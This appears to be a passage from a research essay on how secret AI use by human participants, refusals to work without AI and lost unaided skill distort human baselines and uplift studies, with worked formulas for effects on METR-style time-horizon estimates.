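When the 76 control group members finished or left the study, the researchers asked them how often they had used AI. Sixty-five said never, two said once, and two said occasionally, meaning in at most a quarter of sessions. Nobody reported using it more often, and seven did not answer. Reported use was therefore 4 in 76, or about 5%, and 4 in 69 among those who answered.

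Those four people's answers are somewhat ambiguous. Hong and colleagues describe them as reports of using AI for "study assistance", but the survey question was whether participants had ever used an AI tool "during the study". Someone who had only asked ChatGPT for a recipe while the study was running could truthfully have said yes. Someone else might have thought the question covered only the laboratory sessions, and so not reported asking an AI about cell culture in the evening. Separate questions about AI use in the laboratory, AI help with the tasks at home, and unrelated use would have been better.

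Excluding the four people did not change any of the trial's conclusions, but this offers only limited reassurance for expert baselines, because AI access made little difference to the main result. Four people in the AI group and five in the control group completed the core sequence of tasks. If AI barely affects success, a few control participants who use it will barely affect the comparison. Four assisted runs out of 76 could matter much more on programming tasks that a model can finish in minutes, especially if all four were on the same task.

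The trial also shows how demanding strict supervision can be. Participants had to be available for 156 hours at fixed times in one city, and 81% of them were undergraduates. Few experienced software engineers could accept such a schedule. A one-hour task like munge_data is far easier to supervise, because the baseliner can put their phone in a locker and finish before the first break. Tasks that take 16 hours or more will usually run over several days, so a baseliner could consult a model overnight.

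### What practitioners recommend

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Control participants in an AI study can usually open a chatbot on their phones, and one interviewee expected cheating to be a bigger problem than in a drug trial, where control participants probably can't obtain the drug.

The practitioners suggested several responses:

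- Researchers can monitor the control group and remove people who break the rules.
- After the study, they can offer an amnesty, in which participants admit to using AI without penalty and the researchers exclude the affected data.
- They can keep the AI and control groups apart by staggering their schedules or recruiting from different places.
- They can lend participants restricted laptops or block sites on the network.
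- They can design payments that encourage compliance, so that the study doesn't depend entirely on catching people.

These recommendations come from experience, and the interviews didn't test whether they work. Ten of the 16 interviewees had worked on only one uplift study. The paper shares some authors with the Active Site trial, so its advice about restricted laptops may not be independent of that trial.

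Separating groups matters mainly when some participants have AI and could pass on what they learn. In a human baseline, usually no participants have AI. But if a company uses the same contractors for assisted and unassisted runs, one of them could easily tell a colleague how the model solved a task. Giving the two groups different tasks would prevent this without requiring separate rooms.

### Paying for speed, success or time

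Payment affects both how hard people work and how tempting AI is. A bonus for speed encourages AI use because speed is a chatbot's main strength, and a fixed fee per task has a similar effect. A bonus for success is somewhat safer on easy tasks, where experts expect to earn it anyway, but on hard tasks it gives struggling baseliners a reason to seek help from AI.

Suppose a contractor can earn a $50 bonus and using AI would raise the chance of getting it from 30% to 80%. Cheating is then worth $25 on average. If the researchers catch one cheat in 20, the penalty has to exceed $500 to outweigh that gain. Losing $150 in pay for an hour's work would not be enough, but losing a year of future contracts probably would be. The calculation leaves out conscience, which stops many people from cheating, and the wish to avoid a tedious task, which makes cheating more tempting.

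Flat hourly pay removes the bonus, but a baseliner then earns as much for an unhurried hour as for an intense one and loses nothing by giving up on a difficult task. Honest baseliners may therefore take longer and succeed less often. Someone who uses a chatbot also has a financial reason to delay submitting. Paskov and colleagues note the same conflict in uplift studies, where performance incentives make participants behave more realistically but also tempt the control group to cheat.

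A bonus may have only a modest effect on effort. In Chang and colleagues' pilots, a bonus of ten cents per question raised crowd workers' accuracy only slightly, although this is weak evidence of how professionals respond to a much larger sum. Reputation and interest in the problem may already motivate experts.

A penalty also has to be believable. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT histories donated by 408 weekly users with their Prolific records. In 61 submissions, the conversations showed that ChatGPT had helped and that the study prohibited AI. Researchers made a payment decision on 60 of them and paid all 60. The researchers probably didn't know about the AI use, but a worker who was paid anyway has little reason to fear a warning about pay.

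ChatGPT contributed to only 1% of the 712,930 submissions in the records, including cases where its use was permitted. This is far below the rates from single writing tasks, although the histories exclude other chatbots. AI use was more likely on longer or better-paid tasks, which is concerning because expert baseline tasks are usually both. However, no task in this analysis lasted more than two hours, and the participants were ordinary Prolific workers.

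AI use was also concentrated, with 5% of the workers responsible for 64% of the assisted submissions. If experts behave similarly, an evaluation group that rehires the same baseliners could reduce AI use by vetting people as well as runs. It could start new contractors on short supervised tasks and give unsupervised work only to those with a good record.

A sensible arrangement for most expert baselines would be a good hourly rate, a modest bonus for success, and no bonus for speed. Researchers could tie part of the pay to compliance they can observe, such as a complete screen recording or a short conversation in which the baseliner explains the solution. They should pay in full for honest failures, so that nobody needs a chatbot to avoid losing a day's income.

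Telling baseliners that a person will examine their work may also help. Almog and colleagues paid bonuses for the best image captions and told participants that either ChatGPT or a human would judge them. Participants pasted text into 20.1% of captions when they expected ChatGPT to judge them and 10.4% when they expected a human. Pasting is only a rough measure of AI use, but the difference is large for such a simple change.

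### Whether to believe a denial

An amnesty will work best for people who broke a rule by accident or used AI in a minor way, because they have little to lose by admitting it. Someone who deliberately used a coding agent may still stay silent to protect their reputation.

After the task in the 2023 prevention experiment, the researchers told workers that their pay and Prolific accounts would not be affected, then asked whether they had used AI. Of the 31 workers who had already shown strong signs of AI use, such as impossibly fast completion or formatting copied from ChatGPT, only 11 admitted it.

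A ban may make people less willing to admit AI use without doing much to stop it. Among workers who could copy and paste freely, the direct request reduced the share who admitted using AI from 15.8% to 3.0%. The classifier's estimate of actual use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The pattern is only suggestive because these groups were small, and in another group that received the same request but couldn't paste, 9.1% admitted using AI.

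Almog and colleagues tested whether paying participants would make them more candid about using AI. When they asked 208 participants whether a tool like ChatGPT had helped with their captions, 13 said yes. They then offered $1 to anyone who correctly predicted whether detection software would label any of their captions as AI-generated, and 29 predicted that it would. Of the 26 people who had pasted text into at least 18 of the 20 captions, half still said no. The paid question also measures whether people expect the software to flag their captions, which is slightly different from whether they used AI. Someone who used AI but expects to fool the software should answer no, and someone who didn't use AI but distrusts the software might answer yes.

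Anonymity doesn't seem to make people more willing to admit using AI either. Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11% said yes. Another 1,996 workers reported only how many statements in a list were true of them. Some lists included a statement about having used AI, so the difference in average counts gives an estimate of how many had used it without revealing any individual's answer. That estimate was 14%, too close to 11% to show a clear difference.

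The donated histories suggest that both figures are too low. Of the 408 weekly ChatGPT users who donated their histories, 68% had used it on at least one study. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, so if they behaved like the donors, around 43% of the whole survey sample should have reported doing so. Some workers may have forgotten a single question they asked a chatbot two years earlier, and the donors may not be typical, but the gap is hard to explain without substantial underreporting.

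An admission is therefore much stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose 10% of runs are assisted, 35% of the people responsible admit it (about the rate among the 31 workers), and nobody confesses falsely. A denial would then lower the probability that a run was assisted only from 10% to 6.7%. Asking is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and identifies some assisted runs with near certainty.

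With professional contractors, the promise of no penalty has to cover future work as well as payment for the current run. Researchers may find that promise hard to keep, since they would prefer to hire someone who had followed the rules. An independent person could collect the answers and tell the researchers only which runs to exclude, although in a study with ten baseliners the researchers could easily work out who had confessed.

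## How hidden assistance distorts times and difficulty estimates

Most people who secretly use AI deny it, and logs miss much of what they do, so a remote baseline will probably keep some assisted runs. How much these runs distort the results depends on how common they are, how much AI changed their outcomes, and how the researchers combine them with unassisted runs. The distortion is fairly simple to calculate from these inputs, but nobody has measured most of them for experts.

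### One assisted run in an average

Suppose three people finish a task without AI in 50, 60 and 72 minutes. The geometric mean, which METR uses, is 60 minutes. If the slowest person had secretly used a chatbot and finished in 40% of the time, or about 29 minutes, the geometric mean would have been about 44 minutes.

The general rule follows from taking logarithms, which turn a geometric mean into an ordinary average. Let *t* be the geometric mean time of the unassisted runs, *p* the share of successful runs that were assisted, and *r* the speed ratio (time with AI over time without). The average logarithm is then

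(1 − *p*) × log *t* + *p* × log(*r* × *t*) = log *t* + *p* × log *r*,

so the measured time is *t* × *r*^*p*. In the example, *p* is one third, and 60 × 0.4^(1/3) is 44.

The geometric mean reduces the influence of unusually slow runs but not of unusually fast ones. If the third person had pasted in a chatbot's answer after seven minutes, the geometric mean would have been 28 minutes and the ordinary average 39.

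The distortion varies between tasks because each task has few attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the usual number at about four per METR task, and some of those fail. A single assisted run can therefore lower one task's rating by a quarter or more while other ratings stay correct. The formula gives the average distortion across many such tasks.

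It also assumes that people who cheat would otherwise have been as fast as those who don't. Someone who opens a chatbot after two hours of failure might finish no sooner than an honest expert, so the run would barely change the average even though AI did most of the work. A cheater who waits before submitting also brings *r* closer to 1.

### Why successful runs are more often assisted

METR's ratings use times only from successful runs, and because AI helps people succeed, assisted runs are overrepresented among them. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts at an eight-hour task are assisted. If 80% of the assisted attempts and 40% of the others succeed, there are 32 assisted successes and 24 unassisted ones. Assisted runs then make up 57% of the runs that count toward the rating, compared with 40% of all attempts.

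If *q* is the share of attempts that were assisted, and *s*ₐ and *s*ᵤ are the success rates with and without AI, then

*p* = *q* × *s*ₐ / (*q* × *s*ₐ + (1 − *q*) × *s*ᵤ).

On easy tasks nearly everyone succeeds, so *p* is close to *q*, but the two diverge on hard tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that their baseliners often succeeded less than half the time on the longer tasks, partly because the payment scheme encouraged them to give up early and move to tasks with better expected earnings. A stuck baseliner can instead use a chatbot to finish the task, turning a run that METR would have discarded into one that sets the rating.

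The following example applies both formulas to a short task and a long one. All the inputs are illustrative.

| | 30-minute task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts assisted (*q*) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Success rate with AI (*s*ₐ) | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Success rate without AI (*s*ᵤ) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Speed ratio (*r*) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share of successful runs assisted (*p*) | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Measured time as a share of the true time (*r*^*p*) | 0.98 | 0.59 |
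| Measured time | about 29 minutes | about 4.7 hours |

Assuming more assistance on the longer task seems reasonable, because baseliners have more to lose by failing it and Sehgal and colleagues found the same pattern among Prolific workers. But the 40% figure is deliberately high. At the 6% rate that METR's reviewers saw in recordings of experienced developers, with the other inputs unchanged, the eight-hour task would be measured at 7.2 hours.

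Baseline audits should therefore concentrate on the successful runs. Sampling from all attempts would estimate *q*, which on hard tasks could be well below the share of assisted runs in the average.

### From task times to time horizons

Kwa and colleagues calculate a model's time horizon by fitting this curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the task's human completion time, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%.

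Suppose hidden assistance shortens every human time by 20%. The curve fits exactly as well as before if *h* also falls by 20%, because log *h* − log *t* doesn't change. A model with a true horizon of two hours gets a measured horizon of 96 minutes, and every other model's horizon also shrinks by 20%. The doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizons take to double, stays the same.

A bias that grows with task length also changes the doubling time. Suppose the best models' true horizon rises from 30 minutes to eight hours in 16 months, which is four doublings at four months each. With the human times from the worked example, the horizon appears to rise from 29 minutes to 4.7 hours, which is about 3.3 doublings, or one every 4.9 months.

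The measured lengths follow log *t*′ = *a* + *b* × log *t*, where *b* is 0.82, so their spread on a log scale is 82% of the true spread. The fitted horizons are compressed in the same way, so the measured doubling time is the true one divided by *b*. The fitted β rises to compensate, so the distorted curve predicts the models' successes just as well as the correct one. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the human times are right.

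Hidden assistance on long tasks makes hard tasks look short, so AI models look less capable than they are and their progress looks slower than it is.

An error in the doubling time matters more for forecasts than an error that changes all horizons by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At one doubling every 218 days, models would reach a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving every horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. The error in the worked example would add roughly a year. Progress has since been faster than that forecast assumed, but errors in the doubling time still matter more.

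### A length-dependent error in real data

Kwa and colleagues found a similar error, with a different cause, when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from open-source projects. The human times were estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need.

METR had its own contractors try six of the problems. The four rated under 15 minutes, which METR had treated as taking about four minutes, took the contractors 33 minutes on average. The two rated one to four hours, which METR had treated as taking two hours, took about 2.2 hours. For people new to the code, the ratings were therefore far too short for the easy problems and nearly right for the longer ones.

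This widened the range of task times instead of narrowing it. Claude 3 Opus, a weaker model, had a time horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks but only 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while the stronger o1 had 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Verified, the time horizon doubled around every 70 days, about half the 143 days that METR's own tasks gave for 2024 models. Six problems is a very small sample, and the two sets of tasks differ in other ways, but an error in the times of easy tasks is a plausible explanation for much of the gap.

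Hidden assistance concentrated on short tasks would make progress look too fast. Researchers who know only that some runs were assisted can't tell which way the trend is wrong.

### How much this could matter for METR's results

The January 2026 note by one of METR's lead authors gives several reasons not to worry too much about errors in human times. One is that random errors have little effect. When Kwa and colleagues repeatedly multiplied each task's time by a random factor, based on how much baseliners' times actually varied, the forecast hardly changed. This is reassuring about ordinary bad luck in small samples, but it is little evidence about hidden assistance, which mostly pushes times in one direction.

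METR also argues that even an error correlated with task length wouldn't affect the doubling time much, because the tasks cover roughly a 10,000-fold range of lengths. The worked example supports this for the long-run trend, since spreading the same distortion between short and long tasks over that range changes a four-month doubling time to a measured value of about 4.2 months. But the full range applies only to a trend that goes back to models with horizons of a few seconds. The recent trend rests on models with horizons between minutes and many hours, so the larger distortion could apply to it. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the note's author, raised the related concern that, with so few baselines for the longer tasks, a systematic error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

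The missing baselines also limit the damage hidden assistance can do. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If the other 26 estimates were sound, the four-month doubling time in the worked example would be measured as 4.1 months instead of 4.9. But Kwa and colleagues based some of their estimates on successful runs at similar tasks, so one assisted run can also affect tasks that nobody timed. Experts' estimates also have their own errors, and according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks rely on an expert's estimate because METR couldn't get valid measurements.

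At realistic rates of cheating, other problems seem to distort estimates at least as much as hidden assistance does. A 6% rate of assistance would shorten the eight-hour rating by a factor of only 1.11, compared with 1.7 in the worked example. According to METR's note, baseline conventions could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. METR's January estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. The change of tasks, along with a smaller set of models, lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, a shift about as large as the one in the worked example.

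An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reached a similar conclusion about the trend. Varying the treatment of human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every case. The horizons themselves changed more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between baseliners raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

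In a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a pattern that could change the doubling time. Hidden AI assistance would have much the same effect if it were more common on harder tasks, because a person with a chatbot resembles a stronger baseliner. The reanalysis therefore does not rule out error from baseliner strength that rises with task difficulty, which is the kind that matters most here.

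Evaluators can partly check for this distortion by estimating each task's difficulty from the AI results. Nguyen and Fithian did this using item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. A task with an artificially short human time should look unusually hard for models for its recorded time. But difficulty for models varies considerably among tasks of equal length, so an outlier doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

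Nguyen and Fithian's analysis shows that hidden assistance is unlikely to change the models' ranking much, because their relative abilities depend mainly on which tasks they solve. It mostly affects the conversion from ability to human hours. That conversion is already uneven, because tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. They conclude that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

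Long tasks are also where METR most needs reliable times. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Human accuracy and the difficulty of questions

When a baseline measures accuracy instead of time, the measured human score is

(1 − *q*) × *s*ᵤ + *q* × *s*ₐ.

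With the inputs from the worked example, hidden assistance raises measured human success on the eight-hour task from 40% to 56%, but on the 30-minute task only from 90% to 90.5%. The eight-hour task then looks much easier than it is, and a benchmark designer who sorts tasks by human success would underestimate the difference in difficulty between the two.

Copying answers from the model under test moves the measured human score toward the model's score. Suppose 20% of baseliners copy and the rest work alone. On a question that 30% of people and 95% of the model's attempts get right, the measured human score rises to 43%. On a question that 80% of people and 20% of the model's attempts get right, the human score falls to 68%. In both cases the gap between people and the model shrinks by 20%. In general, if a fraction *q* of baseliners copy, the measured gap is 1 − *q* times the true one.

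Hidden assistance can therefore lower a human baseline as well as raise it. A participant who trusted a chatbot on the puzzles in *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, could have done worse than one who didn't.

Human success rates affect METR's usual horizon only by determining which runs are timed, but some alternative horizons depend on them directly. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines the horizon as the task length at which a model's success curve crosses the human one. If people with better incentives could succeed about twice as often on METR's longest tasks, that horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 35.9 minutes. The estimated date at which models reach human level moved much less, from early to late 2026. Even a smaller increase in human success from hidden AI use could make such a horizon meaningless, because two curves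 that run close together can cross almost anywhere.

### Weaker measured effects in uplift studies

The same arithmetic applies to an uplift study. If a share *q* of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the people who were given it, the measured effect is 1 − *q* times the true effect. The 35% rate in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot would reduce a measured effect to about 65% of its true size. The 5% rate reported in the Active Site trial would reduce it to about 95%, if all such use was reported.

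For completion times, the measured speed ratio is *r*^(1 − *q*). If AI halves the time (*r* = 0.5) and 20% of the control group uses it (*q* = 0.2), the study will find a reduction of 43% instead of 50%.

People in the AI group may also ignore the tools. If 90% of that group and 20% of the control group use AI, the study measures roughly 70% of the effect of using it. Researchers who knew both rates could correct for this by dividing the measured effect by the difference between them, here 0.7. But they rarely know the control group's rate, and the correction assumes that people who break the rule against using AI benefit from it as much as everyone else. Someone who breaks the rule because they are stuck may benefit more.

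This error can hide a real effect but can never create one. A large measured effect is therefore fairly safe evidence that AI helps, even if a few control participants cheated. A finding that AI gives little help with a dangerous task depends much more on the control group having worked without AI.

### Whether AI always saves time

The worked example assumes that *r* is below 1, which isn't always true. Experienced developers in METR's study took 19% longer with AI, and the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey also took longer than the others.

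*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on simple tasks. The 1,237 participants were American adults on Prolific, not experts. 836 completed tasks either alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window on the page, and the other 401 only predicted how long the tasks would take. The 24 tasks included naming Olympic medalists, explaining how to boil an egg and summarizing an article, and all took under five minutes. The researchers kept only acceptable answers, much as METR keeps only successful runs.

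Overall, completion times with and without AI did not differ significantly. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and nothing measurable on the easy ones. People were significantly faster with AI on only three of the 24 tasks: finding ten synonyms for "enjoy", summarizing a long article and editing a long text. On a logic problem, people with AI took about 111 seconds longer, and many of GPT-4o's answers were long and hard to follow. The model replied in about three seconds, so nearly all of the time went into writing prompts and dealing with the replies.

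The comparison may itself include hidden assistance. Yu and colleagues describe a ban on AI and a block on copying and pasting for the people who made predictions, but not for those who worked alone. If some of those working alone used a chatbot, the true time savings would be larger than reported. Hidden chatbot use could hardly explain the whole result, though, because it shrinks a difference without removing it unless nearly everyone cheats.

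The study assigned people to use AI, whereas a baseliner who cheats can choose when to use it. In principle that should make hidden assistance more efficient, but people are evidently poor judges of when AI helps, since participants expected it to save them 68.5 seconds per task on average. AI did reduce the effort they reported, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, so even a baseliner paid by the hour has a reason to use it when it saves no time.

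For very short tasks, *r* is probably close to 1. Hidden assistance is unlikely to matter for METR's shortest tasks anyway, because its own employees timed those and most people can answer a ten-second multiple-choice question faster than they can ask a chatbot.

### Hack The Box's comparison

Data on harder work come from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour capture-the-flag hacking competition that Hack The Box, an online security training company, held in November 2025. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares 120 teams with AI agents to 958 teams that it labels "human-only", counting only teams that attempted at least one challenge.

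Across the 36 challenges, the AI teams' solve rate was on average 3.2 times as high, a much larger advantage than the worked example assumes. If one attempt in ten were assisted and assistance raised the chance of success by the same factor, 26% of the successful runs would be assisted.

The speed advantage depended heavily on skill. The speed ratios are calculated from the median solve times that Hack The Box reports. The last row comes from an IT Brief New Zealand article on the same results.

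| Teams compared | Reported difference with AI | Speed ratio (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| All teams that solved challenges | 43% faster | 0.70 |
| Top 10% | 186% faster | 0.35 |
| Top 5% | 312% faster | 0.24 |
| Lower-performing teams | 12.5% slower | about 1.1 |

Weaker teams often got stuck in unproductive loops with their agents. Even the overall result depends on the statistic used. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the AI teams as slightly slower on average across all solving teams, perhaps because a few very slow solves raise an average more than a median. The AI teams' averages may also include weaker players who would not have solved the challenge without AI.

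Hack The Box's report describes no check that the "human-only" teams worked without AI. Teams seem to have earned the label just by entering the human competition. Players in such contests usually work on their own computers, and the organizers of LakeCTF, another contest, concede in *The no-LLM policy* that they can't absolutely enforce a ban on AI, since players could run a model locally. In its rules for a different event, Hack The Box reserves the right to review timing anomalies and other data for signs of over-automated solving. If some NeuroGrid teams secretly used AI, the human times are too short and AI's true advantage is larger than the table suggests.

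The AI teams are also a poor model of a person with hidden help. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an agent that finished fifth and captured 38 of 45 flags. 0ca solved nothing by hand, and only started the agent, watched it and encouraged it to try new approaches when it gave up. A baseliner who asks a chatbot about two error messages gets far less help. Teams also chose which competition to enter, so the two groups may have differed in skill as well as in tools. The top 5% of the AI teams would be only a handful of teams.

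Skill could also bias a baseline. In Hack The Box's 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. If the strongest experts are also the most likely to use AI secretly, their assisted runs would have been fast even without it. A researcher who compared those runs with everyone else's would overestimate how much AI sped up the work and set *r* too low.

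Correcting a baseline with a single speed ratio is therefore risky. The ratio seems to be near 1 for tasks of a few minutes, well below 1 for skilled people with capable agents, and sometimes above 1 for people who can't direct the tools well. It also changes as models improve, and it falls if experts get slower at unaided work from lack of practice. Researchers who suspect hidden assistance can still use *r*^*p* to estimate how wrong their times might be, as long as they try a wide range of values for *r* and *p*.

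## Experts who will not work without AI, and substitutes

A study that catches every baseliner who cheats could still produce a biased baseline, because a ban on AI also affects who takes part and how well they work. METR ran into this problem when it tried to update its 2025 trial of experienced developers.

### METR's second trial

The new trial began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of the 57 developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller and newer ones. As before, developers described each task in advance and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. But METR now paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

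METR (2026) published the results in February. Returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks AI was likely helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers these data only very weak evidence of how much more.

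The main problem was the ban on AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it, even though METR paid participants to work on tasks they had chosen themselves. Of the participants surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR doesn't report what share of tasks was withheld. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, explaining: "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

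METR attributes the change mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI. The pay cut probably contributed, since some people would do tedious work for $150 an hour but not for $50. Because pay and expectations changed together, the trial can't separate their effects.

Withholding tasks can distort the result a lot. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and saves 10% on the rest, for an average saving of 33% (using a geometric mean). If the developer withholds half of the tasks in the first group, the measured saving falls to 26%, and if they withhold all of them, it falls to 10%.

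Developers reported other difficulties. The table shows how each would affect both a trial like METR's and a human baseline. METR concludes that the missing developers and tasks probably make its estimates of AI's benefit too low. The other entries are inferences.

| What happens | AI's measured time savings | Times in an unassisted baseline |
|---|---|---|
| People who expect most from AI stay away | Too small | Too long if they are the fastest experts, too short if they are the most out of practice |
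| People withhold or refuse tasks that AI speeds up most | Too small | Missing for those tasks, so researchers need estimates |
| People abandon tasks when they can't use AI | Too small if they abandon the slowest work | Too short, because only the faster runs finish |
| People write fewer tests or less documentation without AI | Too small | Too short for work of the same quality |
| People do other work while an AI agent runs | Too small or too large, depending on how they count the waiting time | Unaffected |

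One developer in the trial finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Such dropouts could shorten a baseline even if nobody cheats. If five experts would need 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 hours for a task, the geometric mean is 6.3 hours. If the two slowest give up because they are used to having AI, it falls to 4.9 hours.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which researchers choose the tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise. METR's list of its research through July 2026 includes a survey of 349 technical workers about how much AI helps them, but no results from a redesigned trial.

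Human baselines avoid some of these problems because researchers already choose the tasks. But experts can still refuse to work without AI, and a baseline usually requires them to do all of their work that way, rather than half of it.

### Out of practice

Experts who agree to work without AI may no longer be good at it. An engineer who has used AI every day for two years could be considerably slower without it than they were in 2024. If so, researchers can't simply add newly timed tasks to an older set, because an hour of unassisted work in 2026 would represent less progress than an hour in 2024.

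In an invented example, a task that took eight hours in 2024 takes 20 hours in 2026. Suppose the best models' true time horizon, measured in 2024 hours, rises from two hours to eight in eight months, doubling every four months. If researchers timed the two-hour tasks in 2024 and the eight-hour tasks in 2026, the horizon will appear to rise from two hours to 20, doubling every 2.4 months instead of every four.

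Researchers could look for engineers who have hardly used AI, but few are left, and they are less and less typical of the profession. Competitive programmers still practice without AI, but their problems differ from professional work, and contest problems that take 8 to 30 hours would be hard to write.

The 20-hour figure is the right one for a company that wants to know how its engineers would cope if their AI tools stopped working, but a trend over several years needs a unit that stays the same.

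There is little direct evidence on how much skill professionals lose. The most discussed finding concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the researchers compared 1,443 procedures that the doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

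*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists reasons to doubt that this apparent loss of skill is real. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths also didn't fall significantly, though a real loss of skill would probably have lowered both.

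A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The confidence interval for the change in their odds of finding one, from before to after, runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, without adjusting for differences between patients. The Polish study found a 31% fall, though it counted a different kind of growth.

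The Norwegian result is somewhat reassuring, but it may not apply to programming. The software didn't improve the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may never have come to depend on it. The software also does far less of a doctor's job than a coding agent does of a programmer's.

Experiments outside medicine show that people can do worse soon after losing access to AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reviews experiments in which 1,222 non-experts solved short arithmetic and reading problems. Those who lost an AI assistant after about ten minutes solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had one. People don't forget arithmetic in ten minutes, so the drop may reflect motivation. That could still matter for a baseline, because discouraged experts work slowly or quit. The review also covers Shen and Tamkin's main study, in which programmers who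 learned a new software library with AI scored about 50% on a later quiz, against 67% for those who learned without it. Those programmers had failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one.

None of this measures how much slower working programmers have become without AI. Researchers could measure it by giving new baseliners tasks that similar people completed in 2024. If individual times typically differ from a task's average by a factor of two, about nine old and nine new runs would usually be enough to detect a slowdown as large as the one from eight hours to 20. Detecting a 25% slowdown would take about 150 of each. The new runs would need close supervision, since undisclosed AI use could hide the slowdown.

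### Two errors that need not cancel

Lost practice lengthens completion times, while hidden assistance usually shortens them. The two errors would cancel, even roughly, only by luck.

Suppose engineers now take 25% longer without AI than they did in 2024, and hidden assistance cuts a run to 40% of its unassisted length. The formula for the average distortion then gives times that are 14% too long by the 2024 standard if one successful run in ten is assisted, and 13% too short if four in ten are. The errors cancel when about 24% of successful runs are assisted, but there is no reason to expect that rate. Even then, some tasks would be rated too long and others too short.

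Better enforcement can therefore make new times less comparable with old ones, because it removes the error that was hiding the slowdown. Enforcement is still necessary, since tolerating cheating would make the times impossible to interpret. But an evaluation group that tightens its rules should expect times to rise, and shouldn't assume that the whole increase comes from preventing cheating.

### Human work from before chatbots

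Researchers can avoid both problems by using work that people did before capable chatbots existed. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) to compare the safety of human and AI code. They took 1,695 human solutions to 851 programming problems from CodeContests, a 2021 collection of competition problems, and had three open-weight models write 7,223 programs for the same problems. When they ran the programs, 9.3% of the AI programs that compiled made errors such as writing outside the memory they had reserved, compared with 2.6% of the human ones.

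Nobody had to recruit these programmers or persuade them to give up AI, and they weren't out of practice at working without it. The data is old enough that AI assistance is unlikely, though Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule it out.

But human solutions old enough to predate AI assistance may also be in the models' training data, along with the tasks, unless someone kept them private. This could make the models look better than they would on new problems. Mahmud and colleagues note that newer benchmarks designed to avoid this, such as LiveCodeBench, don't include human solutions.

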